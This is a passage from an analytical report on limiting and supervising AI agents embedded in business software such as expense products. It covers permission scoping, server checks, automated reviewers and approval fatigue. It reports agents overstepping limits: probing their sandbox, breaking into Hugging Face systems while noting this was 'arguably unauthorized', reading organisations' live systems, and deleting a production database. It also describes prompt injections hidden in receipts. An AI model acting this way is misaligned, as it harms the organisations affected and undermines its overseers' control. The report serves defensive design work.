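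None of those organisations noticed. Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026) says every case came to light through a provider's internal review, while Bot Mutiny also credits CERT-In's own search for such behaviour.

These incidents involved general agents under test, so they are weak evidence of how often embedded agents exceed their tasks. But they show that an organisation can fail to notice an agent reading its records. An embedded agent could be harder to notice because it works under a real user's login.

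### Why agents overreach

OpenAI attributes overreach in coding work to overeagerness to finish the task and a tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. The overeagerness probably comes partly from training. When OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face incident, it found that agents had probed the limits of their environment more and more often during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training then reinforced this behaviour.

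The pattern of tasks also supports this explanation. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the total but 93% of those the agents discussed with each other. The agents seem to have gone furthest out of bounds where they had little chance of succeeding legitimately. But OpenAI did this analysis after the incident and says only that the reinforced behaviour may have contributed. Astra's improvement after further alignment training also fits the explanation, but Astra differs from Sol in many other ways.

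More direct evidence links unclear instructions to agents exceeding their task. When the UK AI Security Institute changed its exercises to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra's out-of-scope runs fell from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500. In OpenAI's workplace test, a written policy on when to ask the user for approval cut Sol's failure rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

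Clearer instructions won't prevent every case, because some agents continue after meeting an explicit limit. In the warnings test, the agent continued after running into the restriction. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized", and then argued that the goal was still to find the solution. Users also can't foresee every shortcut. A user claiming a train fare wouldn't think to add "don't raise the travel limit", so the vendor has to put such rules in the agent's standing instructions.

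Overly broad permissions mostly explain how far an agent gets when it exceeds its task, not why it tries. Kanchwala's *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms' Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission* reports that CERT-In blamed exposed credentials and overly permissive cloud roles. In the expenses product, the agent could raise the travel limit only because the manager's session allowed it. Narrow permissions can also fail. The agents in the Hugging Face incident got past their restrictions by exploiting unknown security flaws. But those agents were working on hacking exercises with a great deal of computing power, and an expenses agent with a few narrow functions would have far fewer means of doing the same.

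The vendor of an embedded agent has little control over the model's training, but it can write clearer instructions and, more reliably, narrow the agent's permissions.

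## How should the agent's permissions be limited?

To file a train fare, the agent has to read one receipt, look up a list of cost centres and create one claim. If it runs in a manager's session, it can also delete every draft, approve the team's claims and change the travel limit. Under least privilege, the agent would have only the permissions it needs to file the fare.

Few people work under such a strict rule. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, explains that companies give employees every permission their role might need, because working out a new set for each task would be impractical. An agent that borrows an employee's session gets all of those permissions. But an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out a new set each time. Huang and colleagues found that agents on desktop tasks used only about a quarter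 of the available system calls and a tiny share of the files, which leaves plenty of permissions to remove.

### Session, reduced copy or separate identity

A vendor can give the agent all of the user's permissions (the full session), only those that someone has also approved for the agent (a reduced copy), or every permission approved for the agent, including any the user lacks (a separate identity).

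| Arrangement | Possible damage | Traceability | Engineering cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full session, U | Anything the user could do, which is worst for administrators | Poor, unless the vendor labels the agent's requests | Low, because the product's login and checks already exist |
| Reduced copy, U ∩ A | Only what both the user and the agent may do | Good, if the log names both | Moderate, because somebody has to define A and keep it up to date |
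| Separate identity, A | Anything in A, including things the user may not do | The agent's actions are easy to find, but the person behind them may not be | High, because the agent needs its own account, keys and rules on who may start it |

Pillar uses the full session, which is one reason its agent is quick to install. Microsoft uses the reduced copy for agents that customers build in Business Central, its accounting and operations software. In Microsoft's example, the agent can't delete customers for a user who is allowed to, because the agent itself lacks that permission. It also can't read the list of items for that user, even though it has permission, because the user doesn't.

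Workday's *Agent Security*, the documentation for its personnel and finance software, describes a combination of two of these arrangements. When an employee asks an agent to book a day off, the agent gets a reduced copy of the employee's permissions, and the log records the agent as the actor and the employee as the person it acted for. Scheduled jobs have no user, so the agent runs on its own permissions.

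A separate identity can be worse than the full session if the vendor sets it up carelessly. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) describes a test in which an agent registered like an ordinary background program queried a finance server and got past the restrictions on a particular employee. Okta sells identity software, but security engineers have long known this fault as the confused deputy, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. In the expenses product, a junior employee could ask such an agent for the department's travel costs and receive everyone's claims.

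The reduced copy also has weak points. Microsoft notes that if the agent asks for help, the task continues with the permissions of whoever answers. If an administrator helps with a stuck train fare, U becomes the administrator's permissions, and only A still limits the agent. ServiceNow's version depends on its role-masking setting, which is on by default. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* tells administrators to check that the setting exists, because without it the agent inherits all of the user's roles.

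The reduced copy is the best choice for the Lisbon claim, with the agent named in the log. A separate identity makes more sense for overnight jobs.

### Permissions for one task

A vendor can further limit an agent's permissions to those needed for a single request. Noyan tested this on office tasks invented for a fictional company with six departments. A fixed list limits which permissions each department's agents can have. A small language model then reads the task and predicts which of 15 permissions it requires, and the agent gets only the predicted permissions that are also on its department's list.

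Each of the 15 permissions had a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk, for a total exposure of 31 points. On 100 tasks kept out of training, the departmental list alone removed an average of 8.65 points, or 27.9% of the exposure. Adding the prediction for each task raised that to 26.15 points, or 84.4%. The measure counts removed permissions even if the agent needed them, so a system that denied everything would score 100%.

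The permission should also expire quickly. Workday's access tokens last up to 60 minutes for its own agents and four hours for outside ones, while filing a claim for a train fare takes perhaps a minute. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that ordinary tokens are also too vague. A token marked "email.send" doesn't specify the recipient, the purpose or how many emails the agent may send. The expenses vendor would have to add those details itself. For example, it could issue a permission to create one claim for this user within ten minutes, which the server would cancel once the claim exists.

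*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes that an agent's planner should factor in a penalty for each extra permission and for each one it holds but doesn't use, because agents often pick a powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

Per-task permissions fail when the software misjudges the task. If the user writes "file this fare and fix whatever is blocking it", the model might reasonably grant permission to change the travel limit. Noyan also warns that an attacker who can influence the task's description can gain extra permissions.

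### Named functions instead of free clicking

A vendor can work out the worst case much more easily when an agent has only three functions than when it can click any button on the page. The vendor can also set a rule for each function. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes settings of "always allow", "needs approval" and "block" for each action. A vendor could always allow the agent to look up cost centres, require approval for filing a claim and block changes to the travel limit.

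For agents that still have to click, Microsoft lets customers build a separate version of each page with buttons removed and the ability to insert or delete records switched off. It recommends listing what the agent may see instead of what it may not, which is sensible because a new button then stays hidden until somebody adds it to the list. The server also has to refuse forbidden actions, since an agent may find what the page hides, as GPT-5.5 did when it called a hidden function on the replica hotel site.

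Functions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses this risk. A manager's agent with create_claim and approve_claim could file a claim and then approve it, which most companies forbid a person to do. The vendor can block that pair only if it identifies the pair first.

### Caps on amounts and records

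Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, has an embedded agent that approves expenses. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* explains that customers can let the agent approve expenses on its own only below a set amount, such as $1,000, or only for some departments and merchants. A more cautious customer can require human review of everything above $50, according to Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust*. These limits are fixed rules, so the model's reasoning can't override them.

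The agent's claims need a limit on their total as well as on each claim. With a limit of €200 per claim and five claims a day, the agent can misfile at most €1,000 a day for each user. Without the second limit, it could split a €3,000 conference bill into fifteen claims of €200 that each pass. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization and identified limiting such accumulated effects as one of the main unsolved problems. Adding up euros is easier than judging when fifty permitted searches have together revealed something the user should not know.

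A cap on the number of records an agent can change or delete would stop it from misreading "delete the draft" as "delete the drafts" and deleting them all, but not from changing the company's default cost centre, a single record that can affect 800 claims. An upper limit on amounts also wouldn't catch a claim entered too low, such as one for €1.25.

### Keeping customers apart

The vendor's server should take the customer's identity from the login, never from the model. Then if the agent requests claim 4071 and that claim belongs to another company, the server returns nothing. Business Central lets an organisation give an agent different permissions in each of its companies, but a permission granted for "all companies" applies in every one.

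This protects one customer from another's agent as long as the code works, which Asana's did not for about five weeks. It doesn't protect people within the same company from each other's agents, so an agent working for Marta's manager can still see her hospital taxis.

### Checks on the server

How well all these limits work depends on where the vendor enforces them. The model will usually follow an instruction such as "Never change the travel limit", but not always. If the server rejects the change, the limit holds whatever the model outputs. Surapani and colleagues recommend treating each function call as a proposal that software outside the model accepts or refuses.

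For create_claim, the server could check that:

- the user and the agent both have permission, and it has not expired
- the claim belongs to the user's own company
- the user may charge the cost centre
- the claim is within the caps

The third check also applies to the earlier case of the broken dropdown. If this user isn't allowed to use the department's code, the server rejects it, no matter how the agent found it.

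Suppose the agent reads a €1,250 receipt but files a claim for €1,520, under a cap of €2,000. The user asked for the claim, the permission is fresh, and the function, company and cost centre are all correct. The claim passes every check because permissions determine who may file a claim, and the server can't detect the wrong amount without other evidence, such as the card payment.

### Read-only trials and shadow runs

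A vendor can wait before granting even these limited permissions. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that help run computer services, recommends first replaying past cases, then letting the agent investigate live ones without permission to change anything. Some agents never need more access than that. The agents in *AURA* (2026), which diagnose faults in recommendation systems, can only read production data. They write code in an isolated copy, and a named person is responsible for every change that ships.

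In a shadow run, the agent proposes actions on real tasks but the product doesn't carry them out. While the Lisbon user fills in a claim by hand, the agent prepares a version from the same receipt. Software compares the amount, date and cost centre in the two versions, and a reviewer looks at the differences. The receipts still go to the model provider, so the customer should agree to the trial beforehand.

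Ramp describes something close to this for its approval agent. The customer hides the agent's recommendations from ordinary reviewers, makes sure test expenses still go to a person, and compares the recommendations with that person's decisions before switching on automatic approval. But a customer can miss this stage, because automatic approval may already be on for new businesses that keep the default settings.

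Users' own decisions are an imperfect standard. Ramp found that finance teams often approved reasonable expenses that broke the written policy, so an agent trained to match those decisions could become too lenient. Its staff built separate test sets with carefully reviewed answers. In a shadow run of claims, the agent may also match the user because both made the same mistake.

Shadow runs also miss faults that appear only when the agent changes something. For example, a faulty retry could file a claim twice, but a shadow run wouldn't reveal this because the agent only proposes claims. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide for agents that work on code projects, therefore separates reviewing proposed actions from a stricter test in which the agent writes to safe targets. For the expenses vendor, the second test could use a fictional company with payments disconnected.

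### Gradual rollout

Ramp first limited its agent to suggestions, then let it act on some expenses, and then gave it full autonomy where customers wanted it. Many teams release agents to their own staff first. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 deployed systems. Interviewees said they released internally first because errors had less serious consequences there and people were available to check the work.

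A small release limits the damage but may not reveal rare errors. If the agent gets one claim in 1,000 badly wrong, and the first group files 1,000 claims, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them goes wrong. Vendors should decide in advance how many claims they need before expanding and which results would make them stop. Otherwise, a team keen to launch can explain away each bad result. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting such stopping criteria before a limited rollout.

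### Testing again after changes

A successful trial applies only to the versions of the model, instructions and page that were tested. Tandem advises vendors to save real scenarios and replay them whenever the model, instructions or page changes. Each scenario should include the page, the conversation and the action the agent should have taken. Tandem also warns that an instruction added to fix one case can break four others.

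A newer model can cause problems even if it is better overall. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade would have broken the agent's workflow. Permissions also need review. Surapani and colleagues recommend new approval if somebody adds a payment function or rewrites the description of an existing one, because the agent can then do more than it could when the customer approved it.

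### A switch that stops every agent

One faulty update can affect every customer at once, so the vendor needs a single switch to turn the agent off for all of them, and customers need their own switch. Microsoft lets administrators disable Expense Agent, its preview product for preparing expense reports, for each company separately.

The server has to check the switch at each call. If the switch only blocked new access tokens, an agent with a 60-minute token could continue for up to an hour. The switch should also hold queued tasks and list half-finished ones so that somebody can complete or reverse them. Users should still be able to file claims by hand when the agent is off, or the vendor will hesitate to use the switch.

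A less drastic option is to return the agent to shadow mode. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends doing this when unsupported actions increase, and restoring the agent's access only when new tests justify it. Neither option corrects claims the agent has already filed.

### What tight limits cost

Noyan's results support the objection that an agent with so few permissions won't be worth having. Combining the departmental list with the prediction denied at least one needed permission in 23% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as the predictor instead, denied a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary ones more often. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should keep such denials below 10% while maintaining high precision, and no version achieved both.

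Fixed bans on pairs of permissions did worse in some departments. Used without the prediction for each task, they removed 11.5–13.6% of the exposure in three departments and blocked 6–31% of legitimate tasks there. Most of these blocks look avoidable, because 56 of the 57 blocked tasks did not need both permissions in the banned pair. The software had removed one only because the department's list contained both. Checking for the pair when the agent tries to use the second permission should prevent this, but Noyan did not test it.

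How a vendor applies a limit matters as much as how strict it is. *SkillScope* (2026) describes a test of permission limits on agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code. Removing excessive permissions outright made the agents substantially less useful. Allowing those permissions only when a task needed them cut the number of over-privileged task chains from 249 to 27, and the agents still completed all 249 legitimate tasks.

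Limiting an agent to fewer functions can also help it complete tasks. Tandem reports that after the software company Vercel removed 80% of its agent's tools, a run that had failed in 100 steps succeeded in 19. This is a single case, and Tandem sells agents, but choosing among fewer functions ought to be easier.

Commercial practice also suggests that limited agents are worth having. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of the deployed systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, though the survey closed in October 2025 and teams may allow more now. Microsoft's Expense Agent can only prepare drafts, yet it spares employees most of the typing. Ramp gives its agent more authority, and says the agent fully handled more than 65% of approvals within the company. Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview* claims about 85% fewer manual reviews for early customers, with accuracy above 99%. Ramp doesn't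 explain how it measured that accuracy, and 99% accuracy would still mean 100 wrong decisions in every 10,000.

The stronger reply to the objection is that limits can loosen as evidence accumulates. Suppose a human check costs c per claim and the agent gets a share p of claims wrong. If each error loses the whole amount and a reviewer would have caught it, letting the agent act alone is cheaper for claims below

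c / p.

After the agent handles n varied claims without an error, the vendor can take p as 3/n, as in the language tests, which makes the cap cn/3. If a check costs €2, 600 correct claims justify a cap of €400, and 1,500 justify €1,000. The test claims should include amounts up to the new cap, because accuracy on taxi fares is weak evidence of accuracy on conference trips. When the vendor switches to a new model, n goes back to zero.

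The vendor should base the agent's permissions on measured errors, not the model's stated confidence. *Trace2Policy* (2026) proposes letting high-confidence cases skip human review as accuracy improves, but in its live system for checking delivery records, ordinary rules made the decisions. Ramp found that language models tend to report 70–80% confidence whatever the case, so it had its agent choose "approve", "reject" or "needs review" instead.

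This calculation works for money that a company can afford to lose. A record of successful claims doesn't justify letting the agent email salary lists or delete a customer's records, because the harm from those errors has no comparable upper limit. For the expenses product, I expect the cap on ordinary claims to rise fairly quickly, while changes to bank accounts and company-wide settings stay outside the agent's permissions.

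## Can people supervise the agent in practice?

Permission limits leave some errors for a person to catch. An agent that files a €1,520 claim for a €1,250 receipt breaks no rule on the server, so someone has to compare the two amounts. This works only if that person sees both figures and is still paying attention. Published measurements, mostly from coding agents, suggest that people often stop paying attention quite quickly.

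### Four ways to supervise

A user can approve each action before it runs, approve a plan before the agent starts, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the result afterwards.

| Form | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A wrong amount or recipient, before it takes effect | Harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps | An interruption every time |
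| Approval of a plan | A bad approach, such as raising the travel limit to get a claim through | Swapped digits, because the agent writes the plan before it fills in the form | One careful reading |
| Live watching | An agent that opens the wrong claim or keeps retrying | Function calls that never appear on the screen | Full attention for the whole run |
| Review afterwards | Wrong saved values, and patterns across many claims | The chance to prevent anything irreversible | Time later, plus any repair |

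*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes a common compromise. The agent works alone until it meets a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, and then checks with a person.

People often cannot watch an agent as it works. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 deployed agents, found a "watch mode" in only five. Six of the 30, all business platforms, could start work after an event such as a new email and finish it with nobody involved. On some business platforms, people could intervene only by stopping every agent or withdrawing the deployment.

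### How developers supervise their agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) is one of the few detailed accounts of people supervising agents. The researchers interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at least weekly for professional work, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers.

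The interviewers asked what the developers did before, during and after a run, then sorted the answers into themes.

| Work | What the developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Wrote standing instructions and lists of things the agent must never delete | They felt they had little control, and knew little about how the agent worked or where its data went |
| Planning with the agent | Corrected its plan, split the task into small pieces, sometimes wrote the key lines themselves | They couldn't tell in advance how much detail it needed |
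| Watching it work | Rarely did this, though some noticed unusually long runs | The agent's stated reasons were unreliable, and some found that correcting it halfway didn't work |
| Reviewing the result | Compared old and new code, ran tests | They hadn't written the code, so they understood it less, and each fix meant another review |

Reviewing everything would have taken too long, so the developers used four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the rest. They also trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had learned within the past month, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

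Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That's reasonable, but interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they rarely watched the agents work.

### From developers to office workers

An agent's work is often easier for an office worker to check than for a developer. The Lisbon user took the train and knows roughly what it cost, while a developer may face thousands of lines of unfamiliar code. But the office worker has fewer tools for supervising the agent. Most products have no test suite for an expense claim, and the vendor rather than the user writes most of the agent's instructions.

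The shortcuts probably carry over to agents in live products. The user may read the agent's summary instead of the saved record, or treat a green "Submitted" message the way a developer treats a passing test. Trusting the agent in areas the user doesn't know seems the most dangerous of the four. For example, a user who doesn't know Germany's daily allowance rules can't judge whether the agent applied them correctly.

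Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to have more trouble supervising an agent than the developers in their study did. That seems right when the agent is changing company-wide settings, but less so when the task involves a train fare.

### Approval habits

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most of the actions are presumably safe, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review. But users do seem to think harder about a plan for the whole task than about each of dozens of small actions.

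Anthropic then directly tested whether people pay attention to approval requests. It hired 1,053 people for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of participants refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

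The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing these requests with an automated reviewer. But low stakes can't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes didn't change.

The way people supervise an agent also changes over months of use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving each step to intervening when something went wrong.

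Fatigue could produce much the same approval numbers as trust. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, participants described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure. A product that learns from past approvals could therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as evidence of trust.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

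Inattention also raises the amount above which a human check is worth its cost. The earlier threshold of c/p, the cost of a check divided by the agent's error rate, assumed a reviewer who catches every error. For a reviewer who catches only a share q of them, the threshold becomes

c / (pq).

If a check costs €2 and the error rate is 0.5%, checking saves more than it costs on claims above €400 with a perfect reviewer, or above about €2,900 with one who catches 13.6% of errors. On a €1,000 claim, the second reviewer's check would save an average of €0.68 and cost €2. The vendor can drop such checks or improve them, and most of the recent work tries to do both.

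### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a second AI model, or a set of rules, that checks an agent's proposed actions before they run. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions:

- 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no review.
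- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven.
- After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, the user would have had to decide on all 720 requests. The reviewer is separate from the agent because the agent is trained to finish the task and may treat the need for approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether an action should run.

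Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar system with two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and the second reasons about whatever the first flagged. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. The agent therefore can't argue for its actions to the reviewer, and instructions hidden in a receipt never reach the reviewer.

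The most relevant results for an embedded agent come from OpenAI's computer-use safety benchmark. Adding OpenAI's reviewer reduced the failure rate from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The reviewer removed about 80% of Sol's failures but only a quarter of Astra's, perhaps because a better model's remaining mistakes also look reasonable to a reviewer. Astra without the reviewer failed less often than Sol with it, so the choice of model mattered more than the reviewer on this benchmark.

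In the test with planted commands, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). The testers had approved 800 of those 937, and they stopped only six that the reviewer had allowed. Combining the two would have blocked 943, so an inattentive person added almost nothing to the reviewer's result.

The reviewer did worse on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17% of them, according to Anthropic. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. The same could happen if an expenses user writes "sort out my travel claims" and the reviewer treats that as permission to delete the drafts.

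Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of this kind. They warn that testers misled it and that it never checks actions inside the restricted environment.

Not showing the reviewer what the agent has read also has a drawback in an expenses product. Without the receipt, the reviewer can't tell that €1,520 should be €1,250, so its review doesn't replace the check against the card payment.

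### What false alarms do to the people who handle them

Suppose 50 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a reviewer catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- Correct alarms: 50 × 0.90 = 45
- False alarms: 9,950 × 0.02 = 199

That makes 244 alarms, of which only 45, or 18%, are right. Five harmful actions get through. In general, if h is the share of actions that are harmful, r the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags, the share of alarms that are right is

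hr / (hr + (1 − h)f).

Harmful actions are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than real ones. As an agent improves and takes fewer harmful actions, a larger share of the alarms are false. If only five of 10,000 actions were harmful, about 2% of the alarms would be right.

Checking 244 alarms at half a minute each takes about two hours, compared with 83 hours to check every action. But four out of five alarms are false, so the person checking them may start approving the flagged actions by habit. If that person caught only 13.6% of the real alarms, as in Anthropic's test, they would stop six of the 50 harmful actions, even though the reviewer flags 90% of them. People would probably do better than that here, since nearly one alarm in five is real, but the vendor shouldn't count on stopping the full 90%.

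The vendor can therefore be right to accept a lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms. Anthropic's first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real overreaching ones. Both stages together flagged 0.4% and missed 17%. For the same 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would raise about 892 alarms, of which 47 would be correct. Adding the second stage would cut this to about 81 alarms, of which 42, or about half, would be correct, but it would miss about five more overreaching actions.

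Who receives the alarms also matters. If 400 employees account for the 10,000 actions, each sees fewer than one alarm on average, while a central team would see all 244. Questions about intent should go to the employee, who knows what they asked for, but the central team can more easily notice the same fault across many accounts.

Many alarms don't need to reach a person, because the agent can first try a safer route. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, says that its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption. A refused agent may look for a way around the refusal. Anthropic's system returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI says that in an internal test, Astra never tried to get around a refusal, even when the reviewer was deliberately made easy to evade.

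### When the agent should ask

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around agents, gives two main reasons to involve a person: the action has serious consequences, or the agent can't tell what the user wants. In an example from Anthropic that is close to the Lisbon claim, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the product flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap or what other rules apply, so it asks whether to look up the company's expense policy.

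An agent can also ask for approval too often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human attention as limited, with each request making the reviewer a little more likely to approve the next one without reading it. An agent that asks 500 times a day could therefore be less safe than one that asks five times. This result comes from a model of reviewers, not from tests on people, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured.

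There is little evidence on how well AI models judge when to ask. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. According to The Decoder, 35% of its pauses offered the user a choice between approaches, 13% clarified a vague request, and 11% sought approval before an action. These figures don't measure how often Claude should have asked but didn't.

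The vendor therefore shouldn't leave the most important cases to the model. The server can require approval for every change to a bank account, regardless of the agent's judgment. The model's judgment is more useful for questions that no rule written in advance can cover, such as which of two cost centres the user meant by "the usual one".

### What an approval request should show

An agent's request for approval can be accurate and still leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". Text hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so the user can't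 tell from the request that the file contains raw invoices.

They gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of request. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
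| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of the last design change is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, the last two designs each had seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

Even with the best request, the volunteers let through about a quarter of the unsafe actions. They had only 12 decisions to make and no reason to expect that most requests were safe. An employee who has seen 200 harmless requests would probably do worse.

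The facts in the last design came from a record of the agent's actual calls, not from the agent's own account. For the hotel receipt, the vendor's software could build a request like this:

- You asked: "File my hotel receipt"
- Claim amount: €1,520.00
- Total on the receipt: €1,250.00
- Undo: you can withdraw the claim until your manager approves it

Showing the two amounts together makes the error easy to notice. The last line follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that approval requests should show whether the user can recover from the action. If any value changes after the user approves, the software should ask again.

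The vendor or customer can also test whether approval works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends inserting wrong proposals to measure how often reviewers notice them, and blocking those proposals before they take effect. If reviewers approve proposals without properly checking them, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy allows.

### Should any agent act unsupervised?

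*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks increase as people cede more control to an agent. It describes five levels of agent, from a model whose output doesn't affect what the program does to one that writes and runs new code. At the lowest level, a small inaccuracy affects only the answer, but at higher levels it can make the agent choose the wrong tool and then take a series of wrong steps. The paper finds similar increases in risks to privacy, security and safety.

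They accept that partly autonomous agents can be worth having, but see no clear benefit in full autonomy, which they define as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". An expenses agent with three fixed functions is one level below that, because people still decide which functions exist. Their conclusion therefore doesn't rule out letting the agent file small claims on its own, though it counts against letting it write code to get around a missing function.

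The argument rests on product descriptions, earlier research and historical cases, not on measured failure rates. It is most convincing about the worst damage an agent could do. For example, the agent that wiped PocketOS's database could do so only because it had access to a login that could delete live data. The argument is less convincing about how often things go wrong, which also depends on what replaces the control people give up.

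*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, argues for more autonomy under conditions including that the action is reversible, that an independent and tested check exists, and that reviewers would otherwise face so many actions that they would rubber-stamp them. It argues that when volume is high, people catch less by approving every action than by auditing a sample of the work of an agent with firm limits.

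If 50 of 10,000 actions are harmful, a careful audit of a random 5% will find two or three of them, while reviewers who catch harmful actions at the inattentive testers' rate of 13.6% would stop about seven. But if a single fault caused all 50, the audit has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of finding at least one, and the vendor can then trace and correct the others. Auditing is therefore useful for finding repeated faults in reversible work, but it is unlikely to stop a single disastrous action.

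Anthropic responds that having a person approve each action can be riskier than using an automated reviewer. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted commands because users chose their own mode, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap, and because a model graded the harm.

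Together, these results make a strong case against measuring human control by the number of approvals. They do not justify removing limits, since Anthropic's system permanently blocks some actions and the company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

Two of the 2025 paper's researchers have since accepted part of this criticism. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automation weakens the attention and skill that supervision needs. They conclude that companies should give supervisors breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI, and plant errors to find out when attention is failing. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

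The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It responds that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. The evidence so far is mixed. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often, which looks like adaptation, but Anthropic's testers became less careful within a single session. Evidence of lasting skill loss from AI agents is still early, and much of it is self-reported.

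For expense claims, the loss of skill matters more for the finance team that settles disputed claims than for the employee, who can still recognise the price of a train ticket. The finance team could process a few claims by hand each week before seeing the agent's version, then compare the two.

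## Who answers for the agent's actions?

Suppose nobody notices the €1,520 claim, the company pays it, and the employee leaves before anyone recovers the extra €270. Someone has to bear the loss, and all four parties could have done something to prevent it.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, and a last look at the claim | Compared the amount with the receipt |
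| Customer | Whether the agent may file claims, and up to what amount | Limited the agent to drafts, or set a lower cap |
| Vendor | The functions, the server's checks and the confirmation message | Compared the claim with the card payment before accepting it |
| Model provider | The model's training and updates | Trained a model that copies digits more reliably |

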